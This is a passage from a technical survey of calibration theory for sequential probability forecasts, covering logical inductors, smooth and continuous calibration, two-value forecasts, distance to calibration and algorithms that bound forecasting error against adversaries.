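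Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has an "abysmal runtime" and that its convergence bounds are uncomputable, so nobody can compute in advance how long it will take to converge. The defensive forecaster, by contrast, has an explicit error bound that holds from the first round.

### When the share of true statements never settles

If F_n doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it has a limit point between a and b, so it comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range again and again. In between, it can be far outside the range. The paper's example is a list of statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether one digit of π is even, and these digits lie so far out that no one can compute them in time.

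A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each statement a probability of 50%. Suppose the fourth cluster is true. It contains 1,000 of the first 1,111 statements, so at least 90% of the statements so far are true. If the fifth cluster, with 10,000 statements, is then false, the share of true statements drops to 10% or less. The share keeps swinging as long as the clusters keep changing between true and false, and the reasoner looks well calibrated only on the rare days when the share passes through 50%.

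Laplace's rule had a similar record when spells of weather kept lengthening, but it could have corrected its errors day by day. In a cluster, the reasoner learns the answers only long after it has priced all the statements. Another of the paper's theorems, Unbiasedness From Feedback, covers the market's closest match to the forecasting game, in which an efficient program can settle each selected statement before the market has to price the next one. The weighted average error then converges to zero, whether or not the share of true statements converges.

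### Trusting a later price

Ramps are also necessary when a market prices statements about its own future prices. Suppose someone asks for today's probability of a statement, given that its price will be above 95 cents next month. A reasoner who trusts its later self should answer at least 95%, and the Self-Trust theorem shows that this is roughly true of logical inductors.

The theorem would be false with a hard cut-off. Take a statement that is true exactly when its price next month is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, the statement is certainly false, so its probability today under that condition should be close to zero, whereas the theorem would require at least 50%. The theorem avoids this by using a ramp for the condition. Given that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the market's probability for the statement is roughly 50%. The market can therefore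 rely on its future prices in general and still account for their being wrong about a statement built to contradict them.

### Other ways to find a stable price

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that something like continuity is strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself, but they leave some freedom in how to achieve it. A trader could name a set of acceptable orders at each price instead of a single order. The abrupt trader would then buy below 0.5, sell above 0.5, and accept any order from buying one share to selling one at exactly 0.5. The market can set the price at 0.5 and choose an order of zero. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to such rules. *Market Logic I*, which describes a later market design, uses Kakutani's theorem to let the market-maker set prices with no risk of loss, and *Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof*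 relies on it for a related algorithm.

They also suggest hiding the prices from traders, who would see only random draws of "true" or "false", with the price as the probability of "true". A few draws aren't enough to tell a price of 49.99 cents from one of 50.01, so the randomness would blur the cut-off much as continuity does.

Continuity guarantees that a stable price exists, but not that it is the only one. If a statement is true exactly when its price is above 50 cents, then it is true at a price of $1 and false at a price of zero, so both prices are correct. No trader can profit from either, and nothing in the definition of a logical inductor favours one over the other.

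## Smooth calibration and forecasts known in advance, 2018 to 2022

Defensive forecasters and logical inductors withstand the threshold attack because the tests they face change gradually with the forecast. Those tests use weighted totals of residuals, so they differ greatly from Dawid's original comparison between a forecast and how often it rained. In a 2018 paper on smooth calibration, first circulated in 2012, Foster and Hart kept Dawid's comparison but made it change gradually with the forecast. They proved that a forecaster can pass this smoothed test even if every forecast is known before the outcome is decided.

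### The smoothed score

The smoothed score makes Dawid's comparison once for each day in the record. For day t, it gives every day s a weight w(p_s, p_t), which is 1 if the two forecasts are equal and can be smaller if they differ. It takes the weighted average of the residuals, drops the sign, and then averages the results over all T days:

$$K=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\sum_{s} w(p_s,p_t)\,(x_s-p_s)}{\sum_{s} w(p_s,p_t)}\right|$$

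A standard choice is the tent weight, w(p, q) = max(0, 1 − |p − q|/δ), with adjustable width δ. If δ is no larger than the smallest gap between distinct forecast values, K equals the exact calibration error per round.

In Foster and Hart's example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days forecast at 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days forecast at 29.99%. With δ = 0.01, the weight between the two forecasts is 0.98.

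| Forecast on day t | Total weight | Weighted rainy days | Weighted share of rain | Weighted average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.01% | 200 + 0.98 × 100 = 298 | 10 + 0.98 × 80 = 88.4 | 29.66% | 30.00% |
| 29.99% | 100 + 0.98 × 200 = 296 | 80 + 0.98 × 10 = 89.8 | 30.34% | 30.00% |

Both shares are close to the 30% from pooling all the days. The smoothed score is about 0.0034, compared with an exact calibration error of 0.33 per round. A narrower tent makes the test stricter. With δ = 0.0004, the weight between the two forecasts is only 0.5, and the score rises to about 0.11.

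A forecaster is smoothly calibrated, for a given error ε and Lipschitz constant L, if from some round on K is at most ε for every weight with Lipschitz constant L. The starting round may depend on ε and L, but not on the adversary. The tent weight has L = 1/δ, so a tent with δ = 0.01 has L = 100.

### A forecaster with a finite memory

Foster and Hart proved that a smoothly calibrated forecaster exists for every ε and L. It is deterministic, so an adversary gains nothing from seeing the forecasts early. It uses only the forecasts and outcomes of the last R rounds, for some fixed R, and always gives the same forecast after the same R rounds. Because its forecasts also lie on a finite grid, the whole method would in principle fit in a finite, though enormous, table. The defensive forecaster, by contrast, uses its entire record.

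The proof starts with online linear regression. Each day a statistician receives some numbers and predicts an outcome from them with a linear formula, updating the coefficients as results come in. The aim is an average squared error almost as low as that of the best fixed coefficients chosen in hindsight. Foster and Hart modified a method that Azoury and Warmuth published in 2001. Their version gives each past day slightly less weight than the day after it, and ignores everything before the last R days. Days that old carry so little weight that dropping them hardly changes the predictions.

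The next step uses the forecast as an input to the regression that produces it. With a single Lipschitz weight w(p), the regression takes p and w(p) as inputs for each candidate forecast p and returns a prediction H(p), which is then cut off at 0 and 1. H(p) changes continuously with p, so by Brouwer's theorem some p equals H(p). The forecaster announces that p.

To see why this gives weak calibration, let S be the average of w(p_t) times the residual. Replacing each forecast p with p + 0.1w(p) changes its squared residual r² by −0.2wr + 0.01w², so the average squared error falls by at least 0.2S − 0.01. If the regression's average squared error is always within 0.01 of the best formula's, this gain can't exceed 0.01, so S is at most 0.1. The same argument with p − 0.1w(p) shows that S is at least −0.1. To cover every weight function with Lipschitz constant L, the regression takes as inputs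 a finite list of weight functions whose combinations approximate all the others.

The forecaster can then round p to the nearest grid value. Kakade and Foster's users had to round at random because they wanted forecasts that pass the exact test. Under a Lipschitz weight, ordinary rounding is harmless because moving a forecast by h changes its weighted residual by at most (L + 1)h.

The last step goes from weak to smooth calibration. Weak calibration keeps weighted totals small, but the smoothed score uses weighted averages, and a small total can be a large average if few days have similar forecasts. Foster and Hart divide the range of forecasts into cells of width 1/(2L). Two days in the same cell give each other a weight of at least 1/2, so a day in a crowded cell has a large total weight and a small average. Days in sparse cells may have large averages, but there are few such days. If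 κ is the largest weighted total per round, then for rain forecasts the argument gives

$$K\le 4\sqrt{L\kappa}.$$

This is a costly conversion. With L = 100, the bound guarantees a smoothed score of 0.1 only when κ is about 0.000006.

### Alternating forecasts under the threshold attack

If a forecaster knows that it will rain when the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise, alternating between forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% is enough to keep the smooth calibration error low. That error is only about 0.00005, while the exact calibration error is 0.5001 per round. The smoothed score is about 0.005 with a tent of δ = 0.01, but it rises to 0.5001 if the tent is narrower than the gap between the forecasts.

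But if the adversary moves the cut-off to 40%, both forecasts lead to dry weather, and even the smooth calibration error is 0.5 per round. Foster and Hart's theorem covers every adversary, including one that moves its cut-off from day to day.

Alternating forecasts can pass the smooth calibration test even though someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% makes the wrong choice every day. Hart wrote in *Calibrated Forecasts and Game Dynamics* (2018) that smooth calibration brings forecasting "nothing good", because the test is easier to pass. He saw the benefit in game theory, where people's actions depend on what they expect others to do.

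### Forecasts that have to come true

Suppose the outcome is a continuous function g of the published forecast, as in the bridge example, where a share 1 − P of drivers take the bridge when the forecast is P. Days with similar forecasts then have similar outcomes, so their errors can't cancel as they do under the threshold attack. A smoothly calibrated forecaster must therefore mostly publish forecasts P for which g(P) is close to P.

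In the bridge example, suppose the tent weight has δ = 0.01 and the forecast on a given day is 40% or less. Every day that counts towards that day's weighted average has a forecast below 41%, so more than 59% of drivers take the bridge and the residual is more than 0.18. Forecasts of 60% or more are too high by the same margin. Each day with a forecast in either range therefore adds more than 0.18 to the sum that K averages over all days. If K is 0.01, these days make up less than 0.01/0.18, or about 6%, of the record, so more than 94% of the forecasts lie between 40% and 60%, around the correct forecast of 50%.

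The same argument works for every continuous reaction, including reactions to forecasts of many quantities at once. Staying smoothly calibrated when forecasts leak is therefore at least as hard as finding approximate fixed points.

### From correlated equilibrium to Nash equilibrium

In 1997, Foster and Vohra showed that if players meet repeatedly, make calibrated forecasts of each other's actions, and play a best reply to their own forecasts, the record of play, averaged over time, approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players may act on related signals, as drivers do at a traffic light, whereas their random choices must be independent in a Nash equilibrium. Nobody in a correlated equilibrium gains by ignoring their own signal.

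The 1997 result concerns average play and does not constrain play in any single round. In matching pennies, for example, Ann wins if the two coins show the same side, and Ben wins if they differ. The game's only correlated equilibrium gives each of the four combinations of heads and tails a 25% chance. A record that cycles through the four combinations in a fixed order has exactly this average, although both players could predict every move.

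Kakade and Foster's public forecasts, by contrast, are close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds, and Foster and Hart obtained a similar result from smooth calibration. All players use the same deterministic procedure to forecast how likely each player is to choose each action. Each player responds to the forecast with a smoothed best reply, much as in Hazan and Kakade's algorithm.

In matching pennies, for example, Ann could play heads with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 as the forecast for Ben's heads rises from 45% to 55%. Ben's probability of heads could fall from 1 to 0 as the forecast for Ann's heads rises over the same range. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, a player who switches gradually like this scores on average at most 0.0125 less per round than with an exact best reply. If the common forecast is 50% heads for Ann and 60% for Ben, Ann always plays heads, so the forecast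 for her is wrong by 50 percentage points. The only forecast that matches the players' actual probabilities is 50% heads for both, which is the Nash equilibrium.

The general proof uses Kakade and Foster's argument that the common forecast must be close to the players' responses to it. Foster and Hart conclude that, with probability one, play is an approximate Nash equilibrium in at least a share 1 − ε of rounds in the long run. In an approximate equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs.

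The players need a common forecast. If each ran a separate randomised procedure, they would respond to different forecasts. Using a separate procedure to forecast each player's actions doesn't work either. Two rounds could have similar forecasts for Ann but quite different forecasts for Ben. Ann could then behave differently in each round, and the errors in her forecasts could cancel. Foster and Hart suggest that a "central bureau of statistics" could publish the forecast for everyone. Hart describes a "law of conservation of coordination", under which coordination must appear either in the equilibrium, as with correlated equilibrium, or in the process that leads to a Nash equilibrium.

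Reaching equilibrium is not in itself evidence for calibration as a theory of how people learn, because an exhaustive search gives the same result, a point Foster and Hart credit to Yakov Babichenko. In this search, the players go through an agreed list of candidate strategy combinations one by one. Each plays a prearranged action when satisfied with their part of the current candidate. Once all of them do so in the same round, they keep to that candidate forever.

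### The 2021 simplification

In 2021, Foster and Hart replaced the regression-based proof, which they now called long and complicated, with a short argument based on forecast-hedging. Forecast-hedging means choosing today's forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors. Their randomised forecaster does this on average, and a deterministic forecaster can do it in every round if the bins have no sharp edges.

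What Foster and Hart call a continuous binning can split each day's residual among several bins, in fractions that add up to 1 and change continuously with the forecast. Kakade and Foster's grid of tenths is an example with eleven bins. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the bins' totals, divided by T. A forecaster is continuously calibrated if this score tends to zero for every continuous binning, whatever the adversary does.

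Let G_i be the total so far in bin i, and w_i(p) the fraction of a forecast p that goes to that bin. The forecaster looks for a p with

$$\Bigl(\sum_i w_i(p)\,G_i\Bigr)(x-p)\le 0\qquad\text{for } x=0 \text{ and } x=1.$$

The sum in brackets is continuous in p, so a forecaster predicting rain can always find a suitable value using the three rules of defensive forecasting. With more than two possible outcomes, the forecaster needs a version of Brouwer's theorem.

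If the totals on that grid are +3 at 0.4 and −2 at 0.5, the forecaster again announces 46%, where the sum is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.

| Outcome | Residual | New total at 0.4 | New total at 0.5 | Sum of the two squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the round) | | +3 | −2 | 13 |
| Rain | +0.54 | +3.216 | −1.676 | 13.15 |
| Dry | −0.46 | +2.816 | −2.276 | 13.11 |

The sum of squares hardly grows, whichever outcome the adversary chooses after seeing the 46% forecast. In general it grows by at most 1 per round, so after T rounds no bin's total exceeds √T. With eleven bins and 10,000 rounds, the absolute totals add up to at most √(11 × 10,000), or about 332, which is 0.033 per round. With ten equal, sharp-edged bins, an adversary can force the absolute totals of any deterministic forecaster to add up to at least 0.5 per round.

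One procedure achieves this for every continuous binning. It is also smoothly and weakly calibrated for every L and ε, whereas the 2018 forecaster must be built for a particular L and ε. Because the procedure covers every continuous binning, its error may shrink more slowly for some binnings than for others. With this procedure, the share of rounds in repeated games in which play is close to a Nash equilibrium tends to 1.

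Foster and Hart also took a more favourable view of the weaker test than Hart's slides had. They argue that people whose cut-off is close to the forecast lose little by choosing either action, so they may as well switch gradually, for example by randomising. They then need only the approximate value of the forecast. On this view, continuous calibration provides safety under leaks "at minimal cost". The argument assumes that forecasts near the cut-off are a fair guide to the chance of rain, which the alternating forecasts are not.

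The 2021 paper ends by separating calibration results into two families, according to the theorem that supplies each day's forecast.

| | Minimax theorem | Fixed-point theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | random | deterministic |
| Hedging | on average over the draw | in every round |
| Calibration | exact, up to a small error | continuous |
| If forecasts leak | guarantee fails | guarantee holds |
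| Computation with many outcomes | linear programming | believed to be hard in general |
| Repeated games | correlated equilibrium on average | Nash equilibrium in most rounds |

One procedure finds a fixed point and then draws at random from nearby grid values, which gives exact calibration up to a small error. A minimax forecaster, by contrast, may have to randomise between values that are far apart.

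### Two values instead of one

Gupta and Ramdas kept the exact test but let the forecaster announce two nearby values instead of one. The score uses whichever value is closer to the outcome, which is the higher one if it rains and the lower one if it stays dry. The adversary sees both values before it chooses the outcome.

The permitted values are still the midpoints of equal intervals, and the score keeps its tolerance of half an interval's width. With ten intervals, the two values may be at most 10 percentage points apart. Without such a limit, the forecaster could name 0% and 100% every day and never be wrong. The procedure has two rules:

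1. If the share of rainy days at some value lies within that value's interval, or nobody has used the value yet, name that value alone.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where it has rained too often at the lower one and too rarely at the higher one, and name both.

Such neighbours always exist when the first rule doesn't apply, because it can't have rained too rarely at the lowest value or too often at the highest. Suppose it has rained on 6 of 10 days at 45% and on 4 of 10 days at 55%, and no value's share of rainy days is within its interval. The forecaster names both 45% and 55%. If it rains, the day counts towards 55%, where the share rises from 40% to 45.5%. If it stays dry, the day counts towards 45%, where the share falls from 60% to 54.5%. Either way, the share moves closer to the forecast value. A forecaster who picks one of the two values at random gets this improvement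 only on average.

Gupta and Ramdas prove that with m permitted values and T rounds, the error per round exceeds the tolerance by at most m/T, because each value's total error can exceed its own share of the tolerance by at most 1, however long the game lasts. With ten values and 1,000 rounds, the excess is at most 0.01 per round. They also prove that a forecaster who names one value at random can't guarantee an excess that shrinks faster than 1/√T. They suspect that 1/T is the best possible rate for two values, since an error in the first round seems unavoidable, but they leave open both this question and whether three or more values would help.

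The tolerance remains as long as the grid stays fixed. The total exact calibration error is at most T/(2m) + m, and a forecaster who knows T can minimise this bound by using about √(T/2) grid values. The bound is then √(2T), or about 1,414 for a million rounds, with the two values about 0.14 percentage points apart. This calculation follows from Gupta and Ramdas's theorem, although they keep m fixed. The bound grows more slowly than the $T^{0.54389}$ error that an adversary can force on single forecasts, even random ones.

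Gupta and Ramdas present the pair as an interval, such as "30%, give or take 5", and argue that a layperson would find it almost as useful as a single number. The threshold attack gives a reason to doubt this. The following example, worked out from their rules, has ten permitted values, and the adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast, or the lower of the two values, is below 50%.

The forecaster first tries each value once. It rains on every day with a forecast of 45% or lower and stays dry on every day with a forecast of 55% or higher. The forecaster then names both 45% and 55%, and it rains. The day counts towards 55%, which now has one rainy day out of two, within the interval from 50% to 60%. The forecaster therefore names 55% alone, and the day is dry. The share of rainy days at 55% falls below 50% again, so the forecaster returns to the pair, and the two announcements alternate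 from then on.

After 1,000 rounds, the total exact calibration error is 57, compared with at least 550 for any deterministic forecaster who must name a single value from the same grid. But it has rained after every announcement of "45% to 55%" and, since the first ten rounds, stayed dry after every announcement of 55% alone. The score doesn't reflect this pattern because it counts both kinds of day as forecasts of 55%.

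## Distance to calibration and the error an adversary can force, 2022 to 2026

Calibration scores for the same forecasts can differ widely. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the forecasts are slightly above 50% on the rainy half of the days and slightly below 50% on the dry half. The binned error is almost 0.5 per round with ten equal bins and 0 with eleven. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) cite two studies of machine-learning models in which the number of bins affected which of two models looked better calibrated. They argued that nobody had yet asked what such a score should approximate, and proposed an answer.

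Their answer is the distance to calibration, the least total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For the forecasting game, Qiao and Zheng write it as

$$\mathrm{CalDist}(x,p)=\min_{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_t-q_t|,$$

where q runs over all lists of forecasts that are perfectly calibrated for the outcomes x. Each such list sorts the days into groups and gives every day in a group that group's share of rainy days, so there are only finitely many lists to compare.

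One way to calibrate a record is to replace each forecast with the share of rainy days among the days that received it. This changes the forecasts by a total equal to the exact calibration error, so the distance to calibration is never larger than that error, but it can be far smaller. In the 1,000-day example where the forecast on day t is 1/2 plus t/1,000,000, the exact calibration error is about 500, but moving every forecast back to 1/2 changes the forecasts by a total of only about 0.5. The distance also varies continuously with the forecasts, because changing them by a total of c changes the distance by at most c.

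### Whole days, groups of days and parts of days

Suppose a forecaster says 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half, and it rains on half the days in each group. Changing every forecast to 50% makes the forecasts calibrated and moves each one by 10 percentage points.

If the record has twelve days, a smaller change can correct the forecasts. Three of the six days at 40% are rainy. Moving one of them to 50% leaves two rainy days out of five, which is exactly 40%. Moving one dry day from 60% to 50% leaves three rainy days out of five, which is exactly 60%. One of the two days now at 50% is rainy, so that forecast is right too. The forecasts change by a total of 0.2, compared with 1.2 when all twelve days are moved.

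If the record has only four days, there is one rainy day and one dry day at each forecast, and the smallest possible repair moves all four forecasts to 50%, a total change of 0.4. The method that needs less change would have to move a third of a rainy day and a third of a dry day, and a day can't be split.

Błasiok and colleagues define three distances, which differ in what a repair may move:

- The true distance allows each day to move separately, but only as a whole.
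- The upper distance requires all days with the same forecast to move together.
- The lower distance also allows a repair to split a day and send its parts to different values.

| Record | Upper distance | True distance | Lower distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.4 | 0.4 | at most 0.067 |
| 12 days | 1.2 | at most 0.2 | at most 0.2 |

Qiao and Zheng picture each day as one unit of mass, labelled rainy or dry and placed at its forecast on the line from 0 to 1. They repair the forecasts by moving mass along the line until the rainy share of the mass at every point equals that point's position. The lower distance is the least total movement this requires when the mass can be divided.

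The upper distance is 0.1 per day for both records, and the lower distance is also the same for both, at most 0.017 per day. These two distances depend only on how often each pair of forecast and outcome occurs. The true distance depends on more than these frequencies, since it is 0.1 per day for the short record and at most 0.017 for the long one.

Błasiok and colleagues also wanted to cover predictions outside weather forecasting, such as a patient's probability of heart disease. A repaired version of such a predictor must also base its forecasts on what is known about the patient. But people who test calibration usually look only at pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and many different populations and predictors could have produced the same pairs. The upper and lower distances are the largest and smallest true distances to calibration among those possibilities.

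Błasiok and colleagues proved that smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster's work had suggested for other reasons, always lies between half and twice the lower distance. In the twelve-day record, the residuals add up to +0.6 at 40% and −0.6 at 60%. The weights at these two forecasts can differ by at most 0.2, so the smooth calibration error is 0.12.

The upper half of this result has a short proof. If the forecasts q are perfectly calibrated, the sum of f(q_t)(x_t − q_t) is zero for every weight function f, because the residuals cancel at each forecast value. Moving a forecast from q to p changes f by at most |p − q| and the residual by |p − q|. The weight and the residual are each at most 1 in absolute value, so their product changes by at most 2|p − q|. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most twice the distance the repair moves the forecasts, even if the repair splits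 days.

The other half originally needed linear programming duality. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) give a simpler proof in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*. They keep the forecasts and redraw each outcome at random, using the forecast as the probability of rain, so the redrawn record is perfectly calibrated. The smallest change to forecasts and outcomes that turns the real record into the redrawn one equals the smooth calibration error, up to a constant factor. They then show that letting outcomes change as well as forecasts never reduces the smallest change needed to make the record perfectly calibrated.

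### Randomly placed bins

The upper distance can be much larger than the lower distance, but when both are measured per round, it is at most four times the square root of the lower distance. The proof uses bins, and it works because their edges are placed at random.

Gopalan and Hu give a short version. Let δ be the lower distance per round, and let q be the calibrated forecasts that achieve it. Cut the line from 0 to 1 into bins of width β, shift all the edges together by a random amount, and replace each forecast with the share of rainy days in its bin. Days with the same forecast land in the same bin and move together, so the cost of this repair is at least the upper distance. It has these parts:

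- Moving a forecast to the average forecast of its bin costs at most β.
- Moving from there to the bin's share of rainy days costs, on average, the binned error per round.
- The binned error would be zero for the forecasts q. Using the residuals of p instead adds at most δ.
- Some days fall into a different bin under p than under q. An edge separates two forecasts with probability at most |p − q|/β, and each such day disturbs the totals of two bins, which adds at most 2δ/β.

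The total is β + δ + 2δ/β. Setting β = √(2δ) gives 2√(2δ) + δ, which is less than 4√δ because δ is at most 1.

No bound of a smaller order is possible. If the forecasts in the earlier example are 49% and 51% instead of 40% and 60%, the upper distance is 0.01 per day, but a repair that splits days changes the forecasts by only about 0.0002 per day, or twice the square of 0.01.

Fixed bins fail against the threshold attack because the adversary can put its cut-off at a bin edge. A randomly placed edge rarely falls between two close forecasts. For the forecaster who alternates between 49.99% and 50.01% under the attack, a fixed edge at 50% gives a binned error of 0.5 per round. With randomly placed bins of width 0.01, an edge separates the two forecasts only 2% of the time, so the average binned error is 0.01.

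Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting bins at random and adding the average bin width to the resulting error. Without that addition, a tester could use a single bin from 0 to 1, and any forecaster with the right average would have zero error. For the alternating forecaster, the corrected score is 0.02 per round. This is a safe overestimate, since moving both forecasts to 50% changes them by only 0.0001 per round.

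"A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration" calls a score "consistent" if it is bounded above and below, up to constant factors, by powers of the true distance to calibration. Exact calibration error fails this test because it can be near 0.5 when the distance is almost zero. Average squared error also fails, because someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has an average squared error of 0.25.

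One score that passes is closely related to defensive forecasting. Błasiok and colleagues take V_T, the sum over pairs of days that the defensive forecaster keeps small, with the weight $e^{-|p-q|}$, and divide its square root by T. This score is at least a constant times the lower distance per round and at most a constant times the square root of that distance. A bell-shaped weight does not have this property, because it can make the score extremely small for forecasts that are far from calibrated.

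### What a sample cannot reveal

Suppose a forecaster knows only whether the morning sky is grey or red. The forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on grey mornings and 60% on red ones, but it rains after half of the mornings of each kind. A better forecaster with the same information could change only those two numbers. The nearest calibrated forecaster says 50% every day, so the distance is 0.1 per day.

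In another town, the forecaster sees more but announces the same two numbers equally often:

| Kind of day | Share of days | Chance of rain | Forecast | Repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/12 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 1/12 | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 1/12 | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 5/12 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

It again rains on half the days at each forecast. But this forecaster can tell the four kinds of day apart and could have been calibrated by changing only the forecasts for B and C, so the distance is at most 0.017 per day. Forecasts and outcomes alone have the same statistics in both towns, so no amount of this data would show which distance is right. Gopalan and Hu use an example of this form to show that any score based on forecast-outcome pairs leaves quadratic uncertainty about the true distance.

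The upper distance depends only on the pairs, so this obstacle does not apply to it. Błasiok and colleagues left open how well a tester could estimate it. Gopalan and colleagues proved that the number of samples must grow with the number of distinct forecasts, k. Even distinguishing an upper distance of order ε from one of order ε² can take at least on the order of √k samples. For a predictor with a million possible outputs, that is on the order of 1,000 samples, and for predictors that rarely repeat an output, the requirement can be arbitrarily large.

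The birthday problem suggests why √k appears. The upper distance depends on which days have exactly the same forecast, and it takes about √k draws from k equally likely values before one repeats. Testers can estimate smooth calibration error without repeats because it treats nearby forecasts alike, and the number of samples they need depends only on the accuracy they want.

### The distance in the forecasting game

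In the forecasting game, the complete record is available and each day is a separate object, so the true distance is well defined. An algorithm by Qiao computes it exactly in O(T⁴) steps, according to *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* (Wang and Yang, 2026).

But the square-root relation between the distances is too loose to determine how much error an adversary can force. If a forecaster keeps the lower distance to 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, the relation guarantees only that the true distance is at most 4 × √0.01 = 0.4 per round, or 4,000 in total.

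Qiao and Zheng proved that the true distance exceeds the lower distance by at most a constant times √T. To prove this, they start with the smallest change that calibrates the forecasts when each day can be split among several values. They group those values into about √T values, then round so that each day has only one. They also found that when a forecaster uses few distinct values, the number of values can replace √T in the bound if the lower distance is multiplied by a constant.

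In October 2026, Wang and Yang lowered the general limit to 41$T^{1/3}$ and showed that a gap of order $T^{1/3}$ can occur. Their examples use the whole-number problem of the four-day record. For every fraction a/b in lowest terms with b between k/2 and k, they place b days just below the fraction and b days just above it, and exactly a of the b days in each group are rainy. There are on the order of k² such fractions with on the order of k days at each, so T is of order k³. If days could be split, the repair would need very little movement, but whole days have to move by at least 1/(6k²) on average. The total movement is therefore of order k, or $T^{1/3}$.

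With the gap bounded, Qiao and Zheng could work with smooth calibration error and reuse Hart's minimax argument. Hart's bound is of order $T^{2/3}$ because the exact score adds up chance deviations separately at each forecast value. Lipschitz weights vary too slowly to match the deviations at individual values, so even the worst-case weight gives an error of only order $\sqrt{T}$. Some randomised forecaster therefore keeps both the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration to order $\sqrt{T}$ against every adversary.

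As with Hart's proof, this did not provide a usable method. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) note in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* that it requires solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in $T$. Their four-page paper gives the efficient deterministic method that Qiao and Zheng had asked for.

### Almost one step ahead

The method, Almost-One-Step-Ahead, copies an imaginary forecaster who cheats by looking at the outcome. The forecasts lie on the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. For each grid value, the real forecaster keeps the total of the imaginary forecaster's residuals there. A round goes like this:

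1. Find two neighbouring grid values where the total is zero or positive at the lower one and zero or negative at the higher one.
2. Announce either of the two.
3. After the outcome, record what the imaginary forecaster would have said, which is the higher value if it rained and the lower value if it stayed dry.

Such neighbours always exist, for the same reason as in Foster and Hart's randomised procedure.

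The imaginary forecaster's total at each grid value stays between −1 and 1. When it rains, the new residual is positive and is added to the total at the higher value, which was zero or negative. When it stays dry, the new residual is negative or zero and is added to the total at the lower value, which was zero or positive. Either way, the residual moves the total towards zero, or past it by at most 1. There are m + 1 grid values, so the imaginary forecaster's exact calibration error is at most m + 1, however long the game lasts. Gupta and Ramdas used nearly the same argument for forecasters who may name two values.

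The real forecaster has to speak before the outcome, but announces one of the same two neighbours, so the two forecasts are never more than 1/m apart. Over T rounds they differ by at most T/m in total. To repair the real record, first change each forecast to the imaginary one, and then repair the imaginary record at a cost of at most its exact calibration error:

$$\mathrm{CalDist}(x,p)\;\le\;\frac{T}{m}+m+1 .$$

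Choosing m = √T gives a bound of 2√T + 1. If √T is not a whole number, rounding it changes the bound only slightly. Over 900 rounds, m is 30 and the distance is at most 30 + 30 + 1 = 61.

The following run applies these rules under the threshold attack with m = 10. The forecaster uses the lowest suitable pair and always announces its lower value.

| Round | Pair | Announced | Outcome | Imaginary forecast | New total there |
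|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0.1 | 0 | rain | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | rain | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.2 | rain | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | rain | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 | rain | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | dry | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.4 | rain | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 | dry | 0.5 | 0 |

From round 5 on, the announcements alternate between 0.4 and 0.5, and it always rains after 0.4 and never after 0.5. After 100 rounds, the exact calibration error is 56.2. Meanwhile, the imaginary forecaster says 0.5 every day, and half of those days are rainy. Replacing the announced forecasts with the imaginary ones changes them by a total of 5.2, and making the imaginary ones perfectly calibrated changes them by at most another 3. The distance to calibration is therefore at most 8.2, compared with the general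 bound of 21 for 100 rounds.

The forecaster needs to know T to choose the grid. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) removes this requirement by restarting the method with a finer grid each time the number of rounds doubles. Calibrated stretches remain calibrated when joined, so the distances for the separate stretches add up, and the sum is still of order √T.

### Shading against fair coins

Fair coin tosses force an exact calibration error of order √T, even on a forecaster who gives the best reply of 50% every day. That forecaster's distance to calibration is also of order √T, but Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster can reduce the expected distance to order $(\log T)^{3/2}$ by shading the forecasts, which means announcing slightly more or less than the true chance to offset earlier errors.

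Here is a simplified version for 10,000 tosses. The forecaster says 50% for the first 5,000, and it rains 35 more times than expected, a typical deviation by chance. For the next 2,500 tosses, the forecaster says 51.4%. These forecasts are too high by 0.014 on average, so they contribute about −35 and cancel the surplus. The two totals belong to different forecasts, but a 1-Lipschitz weight can differ by at most 0.014 between 50% and 51.4%, so it recovers only about 35 × 0.014 = 0.5 of the error.

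The second stretch typically adds a new chance imbalance of about 25. The forecaster corrects it over the next 1,250 tosses by shading the forecasts by 0.02, which leaves another 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 of error. Each stretch is half as long as the one before, so there are only about log T of them, and each leaves an error of roughly constant size. This would not work under the exact score, because forecasts of 51.4% cannot cancel errors made at 50%.

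The forecaster can safely leave a large surplus for a while if it knows that the coin tosses will continue. Qiao and Zheng therefore let their adversary stop tossing early, as Qiao and Valiant's does. It tosses fair coins until the distance reaches order $T^{1/3}$, then keeps the weather constant to preserve the error. This forces an expected distance of order $T^{1/3}$ on every forecaster.

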